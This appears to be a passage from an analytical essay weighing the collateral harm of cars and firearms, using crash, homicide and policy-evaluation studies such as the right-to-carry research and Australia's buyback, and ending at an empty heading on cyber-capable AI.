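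The estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because residents of a city may file more claims and hire more lawyers as it becomes more crowded, which would raise insurance costs without any extra injuries. It could be too low because insurers don't cover every loss. NHTSA puts the economic cost of American crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, but at nearly $1.4 trillion when it includes lost quality of life. High insurance costs also don't necessarily mean a high death rate. In 2025, crowded New Jersey had an estimated 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles and thinly populated Montana had 1.43, according to NHTSA. Much of what Edlin and Karaca-Mandic measured was probably vehicle damage and minor injuries, since heavy traffic makes crashes more frequent but also slower.

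I'd be wary of the exact dollar figures, then, but the difference between dense and sparse states is believable, and it supports premise 2.

### The race to heavier cars

A driver can also make other people less safe by choosing a heavier vehicle. Suppose two 3,000-pound cars, each doing 30 mph, hit head-on and lock together. Both stop, so each changes speed by 30 mph. If one owner had bought a 5,000-pound pickup instead, the pickup would change speed by only 22.5 mph and the car by 37.5 mph, which is far more dangerous for the people in the car. If the other owner then bought the same pickup, each vehicle would again change speed by 30 mph. Both owners would have spent more money to be about as safe as before, or perhaps a little safer because big vehicles have more room to crumple, and any pedestrian they hit would be worse off.

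The effect is most extreme with large trucks. In American crashes between a large truck and other vehicles in 2024, 360 people died in the trucks and 3,753 in the other vehicles, according to NHTSA.

The economist Michelle White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, measured the effect for family vehicles. She used police reports to compare crashes between two cars with crashes between a car and a light truck (an SUV, pickup or van), adjusting for differences in drivers and conditions. For each fatal crash that people in the larger vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes killed somebody else.

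Light trucks differ from cars in height and stiffness as well as weight, so White's figure doesn't isolate the effect of weight. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) tried to isolate it in *Pounds That Kill*. Using crash records from eight states, they compared people in vehicles of the same weight that had been hit by lighter or heavier ones. An extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of death by 40 to 50 percent. They got similar results with three methods of ruling out other explanations, such as differences between buyers of heavy and light vehicles. They estimated that the accident costs drivers impose on others total $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon.

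A newer analysis suggests that the tradeoff between protecting occupants and endangering others is worse for the heaviest vehicles. *Americans' love affair with big cars is killing them* (*The Economist*, 2024) examined 7.5 million two-vehicle crashes in 14 states. For mid-weight vehicles, at about 3,500 pounds, there were 6.6 deaths inside the vehicle and 5.7 in the other vehicle per 10,000 crashes. For the heaviest 1 percent, at about 6,800 pounds, there were 4.1 inside and 37 in the other vehicle. The heaviest vehicles therefore had 2.5 fewer deaths inside per 10,000 crashes, but about 31 more in the other vehicle. These are averages, and some of the gap may come from where people drive heavy pickups, but confounding would have to be very large to explain the whole twelve-to-one ratio.

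*The effect of front-end vehicle height on pedestrian death risk* (Justin Tyndall, 2024) found that a pedestrian hit by a vehicle is about 22 percent more likely to die if the vehicle's front end is 10 centimetres taller.

A buyer can still reasonably choose a light truck for safety. NHTSA's tables show that in 2024, 0.63 light-truck occupants died per 100 million miles, against 1.05 car occupants. The tables don't show how many people each type kills in other vehicles. Americans now own 184 million light trucks and 99 million cars. As neighbours also buy bigger vehicles, each buyer loses some of the added protection, but the danger to pedestrians and to people who can't afford a bigger vehicle remains.

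### What regulation changed

Britain began with strict rules. As Xie recounts, an 1865 act limited road vehicles to 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament raised the limit to 14 mph in 1896 and 20 mph in 1903, then abolished it in 1930 because the police found it hard to enforce. In 1934, with road deaths at a record 7,343, Parliament introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas.

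Britain had about 2.4 million vehicles at the time, so roughly one person died each year for every 330 vehicles. It now has more than 40 million vehicles and about 1,600 deaths a year, or one for every 25,000 vehicles. The risk per vehicle has fallen almost eightyfold, and total deaths have fallen even though the number of vehicles has grown about seventeenfold.

Total road deaths have fallen less in the United States. Deaths per 100 million miles driven had dropped from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, and early standards required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of impaling the driver. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), deaths per 100 million miles fell by 64 percent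 between 1975 and 2024, from 3.35 to 1.19. Total deaths fell by only 12 percent, from 44,525 to 39,254, because Americans drove about two and a half times as far. At the 1975 rate, about 110,000 people would have died in 2024.

The rate was falling before the standards existed, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from them. Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that safety equipment saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He compared how often people died in similar crashes with and without each device, so his method can't detect whether a device makes people drive worse.

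Standards required carmakers to install seat belts, but only about 14 percent of people wore them in 1983. States began to require belt use the next year, and by 2024 about 91 percent of adults in front seats wore belts. Among car and light-truck occupants who died that year and whose belt use was known, 48 percent were unbelted. Seat belts have saved many lives, but they mainly protect the people wearing them, so they do little to reduce collateral harm.

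Drink-driving laws protect other people more directly. About 21,000 Americans died in crashes involving a drunk driver in 1982, nearly half of all road deaths. In 2024 the figure was 11,904, or 30 percent. To work out how dangerous drunk drivers are, one would need to know how much driving they do, and the police don't test people who drive home without incident. Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, found a clever way round this. They sorted fatal two-car crashes by whether both drivers, one driver or neither had been drinking. Suppose drivers meet at random, and a drinker is θ times as likely as a sober driver to cause a crash. Then

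(mixed crashes)² ÷ (both-drinking crashes × both-sober crashes) = (θ + 1)² ÷ θ

whatever share of drivers has been drinking. If drinkers are no more dangerous than anyone else, the ratio is 4. If they are seven times as dangerous, it is about 9. Levitt and Porter's answer was seven times for anyone who had been drinking and thirteen times for those over the legal limit. When risk is that concentrated, a rule aimed at a small group can prevent a good deal of the total.

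Licensing keeps the least competent people off the road until they improve. Since the 1990s, American states have given teenagers full driving rights in stages, at first limiting driving at night or with friends. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, road deaths per 100,000 teenagers fell by 68 percent between 1975 and 2024, compared with 27 percent for people aged 35 to 69. Some of that fall must be because teenagers drive less than they used to.

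Compulsory insurance has worked less well as a safety measure. It compensates victims, which was its main purpose, but it also means that careless drivers lose less by crashing. *On the Road Again* found that, in American states from 1982 to 2006, higher legal minimums for cover were associated with higher death rates. This is a correlation, and states may have had other reasons to change their minimums when they did. But it suggests that making drivers pay for harm reduces the harm only if what they pay depends on how carefully they drive.

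Changes to the road can reduce harm without relying on anyone's good behaviour. *Crash and Injury Reduction Following Installation of Roundabouts in the United States* (Retting et al., 2001) found that injury crashes fell by 76 percent at 24 junctions converted to roundabouts. Drivers still misjudge gaps at roundabouts, but the resulting collisions happen at low speed and at an angle. According to the WHO, each 1 percent rise in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4 percent, and a pedestrian hit at 65 km/h is 4.5 times as likely to die as one hit at 50 km/h.

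The gains have gone mostly to people inside vehicles. Deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell from 32,438 in 1996 to 22,713 in 2024. Pedestrian deaths reached a low of 4,109 in 2009 and then rose 72 percent, to 7,080. People outside an enclosed vehicle, including motorcyclists, made up 20 percent of the dead in 1996 and 38 percent in 2024. Buyers will pay for a car that protects them, and crash tests have mostly measured that kind of protection, which probably helps explain why bystanders have done worse.

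### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that the 1966 act had not reduced deaths. A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so some drivers will drive faster to get home sooner. They may end up no safer than before, and pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, are in more danger.

Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from before the act and used the model to project what the rates would have been without the act. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found no such reduction, because the actual death rate was close to his projection. The national trend also suggested that fewer occupants and more pedestrians were dying, as the theory predicts, although a comparison between states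 did not show this shift.

A small change in the assumed trend can create or eliminate a 20 percent effect in a projection like that. Later researchers had better data. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used differences in when states passed belt laws. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. They studied individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers had offset the extra safety by driving faster.

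The long-run death counts suggest that Peltzman was wrong to claim that riskier driving cancels out the entire benefit of safety equipment. Pedestrian deaths fell by 45 percent between 1975 and 2009, while belt use went from rare to normal. People were also walking less, so the decline doesn't rule out a partial effect. Pedestrian deaths rose substantially after 2009, but most people already wore belts by then, so belts are an unlikely cause. Drivers probably do offset some of the benefit of safety equipment by taking more risks, and probably offset more of it when they can feel the equipment working, as with better brakes.

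### Similar numbers of cars, different death rates

Countries with similar car ownership can have very different road death rates. The United States has about 910 vehicles per 1,000 people and Australia about 800, but in 2024 the American death rate was 11.5 per 100,000 people and the Australian rate about 4.8. Americans drive farther, which may account for half of the gap or more. The rest must come from how, where and what people drive. Australia made seat belts compulsory in the early 1970s, more than a decade before most American states, and its police stop drivers at random to test their breath.

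*Motor Vehicle Crash Deaths* (Yellman and Sauber-Schatz, 2022) compared the United States with 28 other high-income countries. The United States had the highest crash death rate in 2019, at 2.3 times the average of the others.

American states differ nearly as much, although they share the same federal standards for new cars. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 are 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 0.62 in Minnesota, compared with 1.52 in Mississippi and 1.59 in New Mexico. Rhode Island was lower still, at 0.47, but it had only 37 deaths, so its rate varies a lot from year to year. Massachusetts is crowded, and slow traffic kills fewer people, but Minnesota's rate is almost as low even though it has many fast rural roads.

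Poorer countries bear most of the harm. They have about 60 percent of the world's vehicles but 92 percent of its road deaths, according to WHO, or nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as rich countries. Their roads carry more pedestrians and motorcycles, and many of their cars lack basic safety equipment. Road deaths are nonetheless falling worldwide. *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (Stobbe, 2026) reports a study in which the global death rate fell by more than 30 percent between 1990 and 2023, with much less improvement in poorer countries. Since 2011 the world has added more than a billion motor vehicles, yet the number of deaths has fallen by 9 percent, according to *WHO new data*, from the road-safety charity iRAP. WHO's headline figure, a 21 percent fall, is for deaths per person.

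So premise 4 is true of cars, but the total harm depends heavily on what a country does to reduce it. One country can have less than half as many deaths as another with only slightly more cars per person.

### Cars as weapons

Almost all of this harm is unintentional. In July 2016 a man deliberately drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, about as many as died on French roads every nine days that year. An attack by a driver in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 killed 14 people, about as many as died on American roads every three hours in 2024, when deaths averaged 107 a day. No complete worldwide count of murders by car seems to exist, but even a thousand a year would be less than 0.1 percent of road deaths.

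Most adults in rich countries have been able to get hold of a car for decades, so lack of access can't explain why the deliberate share of harm from cars is so small. Car attacks on crowds became more common in the 2010s, after jihadist groups began urging their followers to carry them out, although cars were no easier to get than before. With cars, at least, the amount of deliberate harm seems to depend more on motive and imitation than on access. Cities have mostly responded by installing bollards and barriers, because a driving test can't identify people who intend to kill.

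## Firearms: whether armed defence cancels armed attack

Guns are a better test than cars of Dean's claim that armed people deter attackers, because nearly all the harm from guns is deliberate rather than accidental, as it is with cars.

### Who dies

Gunshots killed 44,447 Americans in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*, which draws on death certificates.

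| Type of gun death, United States, 2024 | Deaths | Collateral harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 27,593 | No, except perhaps with someone else's gun |
| Homicide | 15,364 | Yes |
| Shooting by police | 636 | Yes, by the letter of the definition |
| Accident | 450 | Some of them |
| Undetermined | 404 | Unknown |

Homicides are 35 percent of the total, and adding police shootings and all accidents brings the collateral share to 37 percent. A few hundred of the homicides each year are killings in self-defence, which defenders of gun ownership would count as a benefit.

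RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) estimates that Americans own 265 to 393 million guns. That works out at one homicide a year for every 17,000 to 26,000 guns, close to the rate for cars of one collateral death for every 11,000 to 21,000 vehicles. Fatal accidents are far rarer, at about one for every 600,000 to 900,000 guns. Safer triggers and better training could prevent some of these accidents but would hardly reduce the total number of deaths.

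Preliminary figures for 2025 are lower. USAFacts' *How many people die from gun-related injuries* reports 12 gun deaths per 100,000 people, slightly above the 11.2 for motor vehicles. About two thirds of the gun deaths were suicides. The Gun Violence Archive, which excludes suicides, counted more than 14,600 people killed and 26,100 injured that year, according to Newswav's *Over 40,000 shot in US in 2025*.

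The number of killings doesn't simply follow the number of guns. Gun homicides fell by 40 percent between 1993 and 2014, though Americans kept buying guns. Gun homicides then rose to a record 20,958 in 2021 and fell by 27 percent in the next three years, while Americans bought roughly 15 million guns a year, according to RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes*. So the risk per gun can halve or double within a couple of decades for reasons largely unrelated to the number of guns. These swings are much larger than the effects most gun laws could plausibly have, so researchers struggle to detect those effects.

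### Guns and killings across countries

The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated in *Global Firearms Holdings* that civilians owned about 857 million guns in 2017, up from 650 million in 2006. It attributed 393 million of them to the United States, or about 120 for every 100 residents. These estimates are rough, and Reason's *Civilians Around the World Become Better Armed* notes that guns made in small workshops and homes are a major source of uncertainty.

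The United States has far more gun deaths per person than other rich countries, but not the most in the world. Pew Research Center reports a US rate of 13.2 per 100,000 in 2023, compared with 45.8 in Venezuela, 40.4 in El Salvador, 19.8 in Mexico and 17.4 in Brazil. The Small Arms Survey estimates that each of those four countries has fewer than 20 civilian guns per 100 people.

Comparisons between countries, such as America and Japan, don't show whether guns prevent murder or cause it, because countries also differ in their gangs, police, courts and poverty. People also often buy guns because they already live somewhere violent, so the violence may cause the ownership. Comparisons between American states have the same problem. New Hampshire and Idaho have many guns but had only 0.9 and 1.3 gun homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, while the rate in Washington, D.C., was 18. Gun ownership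 is much more closely linked to suicide. RAND (2026) found that household gun ownership accounts statistically for 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined. But most of the people who die this way are users, so the finding is weak evidence about collateral harm.

### The case for deterrence

A better test is to see what happens in one place when its law changes. In 1980 most American states either banned people from carrying a hidden handgun or let officials decide who could. Over the next few decades most of them adopted "shall-issue" laws, under which officials must give a permit to anyone who meets set conditions, such as passing a background check. Researchers use the term "right-to-carry" for these laws and for "permitless carry" laws, under which a legal gun owner needs no permit.

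The best-known case for right-to-carry laws is Lott and Mustard's *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1997). They used crime data for American counties from 1977 to 1992, when ten states adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws cut murders by nearly 8 percent and violent crime by about 5 percent. They calculated that if all the other states had had such laws in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders, 4,000 fewer rapes and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults that year. Property crime rose, which they took as a sign that criminals were switching to crimes where they wouldn't meet the victim.

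The argument depends on the guns being hidden. A mugger who can see who is armed will rob somebody else, so a visible gun protects its owner partly by shifting the risk to other people. If the mugger can't tell, everyone on the street is a little safer, including people who would never carry a gun. Economists call this an external benefit, because gun owners protect neighbours who don't pay for it. If the benefit is large enough, it reverses premise 2. Lott and Mustard estimated that each additional permit was worth up to $5,000 a year to society.

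Hidden protection works this way in at least one other case. Lojack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car, lets police find the car after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, and Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in a 1998 study that car theft fell overall where Lojack became available. But Lojack can't be used to attack anyone, so this precedent supports only the deterrence half of the argument.

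The working paper behind the article, Lott and Mustard (1996), reports that residents were at home during only 13 percent of American burglaries, compared with almost half of those in Canada and Britain, where fewer people had guns. It also cites a survey in which 56 percent of prisoners said that criminals wouldn't attack someone they knew to be armed. Permit holders seemed to behave well, as Florida issued 221,443 licences between October 1987 and April 1994 and the holders committed only 18 crimes involving firearms. Lott has also reported the argument that guns help women and elderly people defend themselves against attackers, who are usually stronger, and this is a benefit even if crime rates stay the same.

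It is much less clear how often people defend themselves with guns. Lott and Mustard cite one estimate of about 80,000 defensive uses a year and another of up to 2.5 million. The low figure comes from a large government survey that asks people about self-defence only if they say they were the victim of a crime. The high one comes from a private telephone survey, where a few false or misremembered answers can add hundreds of thousands of incidents when researchers scale the results up to the whole country. No one has reconciled the two estimates.

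### Why the first results didn't settle it

The basic model behind most of this research is

ln(crime rate) = place effect + year effect + controls + δ × law

where "law" is 1 if the place has a right-to-carry law that year and 0 otherwise. The place effect allows for the fact that Louisiana always has more murders than Maine, and the year effect for changes across the whole country. The controls are things such as income, age and arrest rates. What remains is δ. If δ is −0.05, the law cut crime by about 5 percent.

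A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in a 2004 report. Its chapter, the National Academies' *Right-to-Carry Laws*, describes how the committee tried to reproduce the results. The original data had been lost, but the committee got nearly the same figures from a reconstructed version. When it used a corrected data set for the same years, the estimated drop in violent crime shrank from 4.9 percent to 1.8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for robbery changed from a fall to a rise, but the estimated drop in murder grew to 9 percent.

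Other modelling choices affected the estimates just as much. When Mark Duggan removed all the controls except the place and year effects, rape and robbery appeared to rise. Dan Black and Daniel Nagin let the effect differ between states and estimated that murders fell 28 percent in Florida and rose 72 percent in West Virginia. In the large counties they studied, leaving out Florida reduced the estimated overall fall in murders from 9 percent to 1 percent. Lott (1998) replied that fewer than 1 percent of the regressions he had reported were sensitive to including Florida.

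The committee decided that it couldn't draw strong conclusions in either direction. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented, arguing that the evidence did show a fall in murders, and the others wrote a response disagreeing with him. The committee's caution seems right to me given those numbers. When plausible versions of a model differ on whether an effect is positive or negative, the version with the most appealing story isn't especially likely to be correct.

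### Later studies

The best-known later study is *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017), a working paper published in a journal in 2019. It used data up to 2014 and a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a law, the researchers looked for a weighted average of other states' crime rates that had followed the same path as its own beforehand, then used that average to estimate what would have happened without the law.

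In an invented example, a state has 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people when it adopts its law. For years, its rate has closely matched a weighted average of two other states' rates, 60 percent from one and 40 percent from the other. Ten years later, the average is 400 and the state's rate is 456. Crime in the state has fallen, but it is 14 percent higher than the comparison suggests it would have been without the law. So it isn't enough to observe, as in the headline of Lott (2026) in *Gun Safety*, that violent crime is dropping as more Americans carry guns, because it could have dropped further.

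Across 33 states that adopted right-to-carry laws between 1981 and 2007, Donohue and colleagues found violent crime 13 to 15 percent higher after ten years than in synthetic versions of those states. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis as if the laws had begun in other places, and the real effect stood out from those results. They also estimated a rise in murder, but it was not statistically significant.

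Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell disputed nearly all of this in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?* (2019). They argued that the synthetic controls left out the main causes of crime, and reported that violent crime fell in more states than it rose in, with no significant effect overall. They also objected to weighting states by population in the simpler models. Weighting makes Texas count for much more than Wyoming, so the result describes what happened to the average person rather than in the average state. In *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* (2019), Donohue and colleagues answered that coding errors affected every estimate in the critique, and that its own synthetic-control figures, when added up, implied a 16 percent rise in violent crime.

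Moody and Lott raise a different problem in *Do Right-to-Carry Concealed Weapons Laws Still Reduce Crime?* Most states already had right-to-carry laws by the 2000s, so some studies compare new adopters with old ones, which are a bad baseline if a law's effects build up over many years. Statisticians now recognise this as a general flaw in the basic model above. It is less of a problem for the synthetic controls, which Donohue and colleagues built from states that had no such law during the ten years compared.

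The objection I find hardest to dismiss comes from *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?* (VerBruggen, 2022), a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. If guns turn fights into killings, as the usual argument against them holds, looser laws should raise murders more than other violence. The 2019 study found a clear effect only on violence in general. Police count almost every murder but record an assault only if someone reports it, so the clearer result came from the less complete data. VerBruggen also grouped states by the decade in which they changed their laws, graphed each group's homicide rate, and saw no break in the trend when the laws came in.

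The laws also vary. VerBruggen got a Wisconsin permit after an $89 class that lasted several hours and involved no shooting. In Washington, D.C., the law professor Randy Barnett had to apply in person at police headquarters, give fingerprints and do 18 hours of training. Both places count as shall-issue, so a study that codes both as 1 averages over quite different policies.

### How legal guns might raise crime

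Permit holders commit few gun crimes, as both sides mostly agree, so it's not obvious how letting them carry guns could raise violent crime by a tenth or more. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?*, looked for other explanations in data from 217 large cities over 41 years. They found that after a right-to-carry law, gun theft rose by 50 percent and the share of violent crimes police solved fell by 9 to 18 percent.

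People who carry a gun sometimes leave it in the car, where thieves can steal it. In one North Carolina county, permit holders were 268 percent more likely to have a gun stolen than similar people without permits. Police may spend more time on permits, thefts and road-rage calls, and may search people for illegal guns less readily when many people carry guns legally. Criminals may also be more likely to bring a gun if the victim might have one, which is the pressure to arm described in the first section.

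An earlier draft, *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (2022), reports that violent crime in the 65 largest cities rose by 20 percent after a right-to-carry law. Violence tended to increase most in the cities where gun theft rose most and the number of crimes solved fell most, and these two changes together might explain at least 30 percent of the rise. The researchers measured gun theft by the dollar value of the stolen guns, not by their number. The first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More guns, more crime?* (2022), used 47 cities and put the rise in gun theft at 35 percent, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Moody and Lott deny that either mechanism operates, according to the NRA's *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024).

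If theft does matter, the implications go beyond carrying laws. A careful owner who passes every check and never fires the gun can still arm a criminal if it is stolen. Vetting individual owners won't reveal that risk, because it depends on what other people do with the gun.

A newer study, published in July 2026 and described by Parker in *Guns in Public*, covers eleven states that dropped their permit requirements for carrying guns between 2015 and 2019. In the year after the change, violent crime rose by about 7 percent and assaults with guns by about 12 percent. Assaults without guns didn't change significantly, which makes it less likely that these states were becoming more violent for some other reason. Gun assaults started to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks existing owners began carrying more as soon as they heard the news, but something else may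 already have been pushing assaults up. The states were also less urban than average, and these figures cover only one year.

### RAND's grades

RAND, a research organisation, has spent ten years grading this literature. The fifth and final edition of its review, published in January 2026, covers 18 kinds of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. Its highest grade, "supportive", means that several good studies agree. RAND once rated the evidence that shall-issue laws increase violence as "limited", but raised it to supportive in 2023. According to We Are The Mighty, a site for military readers, the 2026 edition gives a supportive grade to the evidence that these laws increase total homicides, gun homicides and violent crime. This somewhat weakens VerBruggen's point about murders.

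RAND also gave its top grade in 2023 to evidence that "stand-your-ground" laws increase gun homicides. These laws let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. RAND's Rosanna Smart told Governing that justified killings, in which victims shoot criminals, were too few to explain the extra deaths.

A supportive grade means that RAND is fairly confident about the direction of an effect, not that the effect is large. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that any study of state laws has limited statistical power because there are only 50 states to compare.

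I think right-to-carry laws probably increase violent crime somewhat, perhaps by around 10 percent, though there is a reasonable chance the true effect is close to zero. A large reduction now looks unlikely. The studies measure a net effect, so deterrence could still be preventing many crimes while theft, quarrels and weaker policing cause slightly more. But Dean's argument requires deterrence to outweigh those harms, and it doesn't seem to. One reason may be that victims seldom get the chance to use a gun, since attackers choose the moment and most victims have no time to respond. Over five years, American victims used or threatened to use a gun in only 0.8 percent of violent crimes, in a country with some 300 million guns.

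Dean's example, the mass shooter, is also an unusual case. Attacks that meet the FBI's definition of an active shooter killed 23 people in 2024. Mass shootings, by the broadest common definition, killed 510, or about 3 percent of gun homicide victims.

All of this evidence concerns small changes in a country that already had hundreds of millions of guns, so we can't infer from it what would happen if nobody had a gun or if everyone did.

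### Harm to neighbours and families

Carrying laws concern guns in public, but most guns stay at home. In *The Social Costs of Gun Ownership* (2006), Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig estimated what a household with a gun costs everybody else. Few surveys measure gun ownership by county, so Cook and Ludwig used the share of suicides that involve a gun, which closely tracks ownership where both are known. In 20 years of county and state data, a 10 percent increase in gun ownership was followed by a 1 to 3 percent increase in homicides, all of it in gun homicides.

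Suppose that about 50 million American households have guns, and that 10 percent more gun-owning households would mean 2 percent more homicides. Another 5 million gun-owning households would then add about 400 homicides a year to the present 20,000, or one for every 12,500 new households. Cook and Ludwig put the cost to society at $100 to $1,800 a year for each gun-owning household, depending on which estimate one uses and how one values a life. They tried to rule out the possibility that the link arises because people buy guns in response to crime, by relating homicides to ownership in the previous year. But fear of crime can build up over several years, so this may not have removed the problem entirely.

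As with cars, a gun owner has no reason to think about a risk of one in 12,500. Insurers bill for the added cost of driving in heavy traffic, but not for this risk.

In *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022), David Studdert and colleagues used voter rolls and the state's handgun records for 2004 to 2016 to follow 17.6 million adults who didn't own handguns. Nearly 600,000 of them began living with a handgun owner during the study, either because they moved in together or because someone in the home bought a gun. Those people were 2.3 times as likely as the others to die by homicide, and about seven times as likely to be shot dead at home by a spouse or partner. Women made up 84 percent of those killed this way.

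The absolute risk was small, since homicide killed only 2,293 people in the whole group over twelve years. People may also buy guns because they live in dangerous places or have dangerous relationships, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. But if a gun at home made the household much safer overall, it would be surprising for the people in it to die by homicide more than twice as often. These people hadn't bought the gun, so they are bystanders by the definition used here, although some no doubt wanted it in the house.

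### What regulation reached

Since 1994, federal law has required licensed dealers in the United States to make sure buyers pass a background check. In a study published in 2000, Ludwig and Cook compared the 32 states where this was new with the 18 that already had similar rules, and found no detectable difference in adult homicide rates afterwards. The checks miss most of the people who go on to use guns in crimes. In a 2016 government survey of prisoners who had a gun during their offence, only about 10 percent had got it from a shop or other retail source, while 43 percent had bought it on the street or the underground market. Federal law doesn't require a check when one private person sells a gun to another.

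Licensing the buyer seems to work better. Permit-to-purchase laws require people to get a permit before buying a gun, often by applying in person and giving fingerprints, and usually cover private sales too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Gun Violence Solutions, which favours these laws, associates them with 11 percent fewer gun homicides in urban counties. RAND is more cautious, but in its 2026 review it is more confident than in earlier editions that they may reduce homicides. One plausible reason is that people who buy guns for criminals are less willing to do so after giving the police their fingerprints. RAND also gives its highest grade to the evidence that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce homicides and self-inflicted injuries among young people. Those laws regulate how people store guns without limiting adults' freedom to own them.

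Australia went much further after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Its governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, required licences and registration, and bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's total. Australia had 13 shootings that killed five or more victims in the 18 years before these reforms, and none from 1997 to May 2016. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) compared states that handed in more guns with states that handed in fewer, and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent. Its estimate for gun homicides was similar but much less precise. Homicides were already falling before 1996, and fewer than a hundred a year involved guns, so it is hard to say how many gun homicides the buyback prevented.

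Licensing can keep guns from people with a bad record, but it can't do much about someone who hasn't yet done anything wrong. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. According to police, one of them had a licence and six registered guns.

In the United States, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits that would make gun manufacturers and sellers pay for crimes that other people commit with their products. Its exceptions include lawsuits over defective guns and lawsuits against companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue Remington, whose insurers paid $73 million to settle in 2022.

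Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued several American manufacturers in 2021, but over sales rather than marketing. It argued that they had broken the law by knowingly helping dealers make illegal sales to traffickers. Mexico has a single legal gun shop, and a large share of the guns its police recover at crime scenes come from the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the companies aided any illegal sales, since knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them wasn't enough.

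The maker keeps the revenue from a gun that ends up with a cartel and pays nothing for the killings. This is a clear external cost, borne by people who have no vote where the guns are sold. The rule is less peculiar to guns than critics sometimes imply, since Ford isn't expected to pay when a drunk driver kills someone in one of its cars. But governments closely regulate the design of cars for safety, whereas Congress has barred the federal consumer-safety agency from doing the same for guns.

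### Guns as files

All these rules assume that somebody makes the gun and somebody sells it, which is less true of home-made guns. In the 2010s American companies began to sell kits of parts that a buyer could finish at home. They treated the kits as unregulated parts, so the finished guns, which police call ghost guns, had no serial numbers and the buyers went through no background checks. Police forces sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, still a small fraction of the several hundred thousand guns they send each year.

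In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule that treated many gun-making kits as guns. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that a kit someone can quickly turn into a working gun is a firearm under the 1968 Gun Control Act, much as people might call an unassembled table a table. Sellers of such kits must now have a licence, mark the parts with serial numbers and run background checks. The Court didn't decide how much work a kit can leave to the buyer before it stops counting as a firearm.

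The decision worked because the kits still had sellers, which a 3D-printed gun may not have. In 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed put the design for a mostly plastic pistol online. Within days the State Department ordered it to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times and copied them to other sites. The federal government and several states then spent years in court over whether anyone may publish such files, while the files stayed in circulation. A rule that makes companies stop selling kits can't recall a design that people have already copied, and anyone who improves the design can share the new version for free.

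Turning a downloaded design into a working gun still takes equipment, materials, ammunition and patience, which has so far kept the number of such guns down. Governments can also regulate ammunition even when they can't regulate the design. Most criminals in the United States have no reason to print a gun when they can buy an ordinary one on the street. Printing is more attractive where guns are scarce, but home-made guns have often worked badly. In 2019 a man with several of them tried to attack a synagogue in Halle, Germany. He couldn't get through the door and his guns kept jamming, but he killed two people outside. But in 2022 a man used a gun he had built himself to kill the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in Japan, where guns usually kill fewer than ten people a year.

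Strict gun laws didn't stop a man from building a gun and killing Shinzo Abe, but they have kept such killings very rare in Japan, because few people want a gun badly enough to build one. The laws provide this protection only while guns remain difficult to build. If a downloaded design could become a reliable weapon without the user needing equipment, materials or skill, far more people might be willing to use it than are now willing to build a gun.

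## Cyber-capable AI: what is now widely available and what harm it has done

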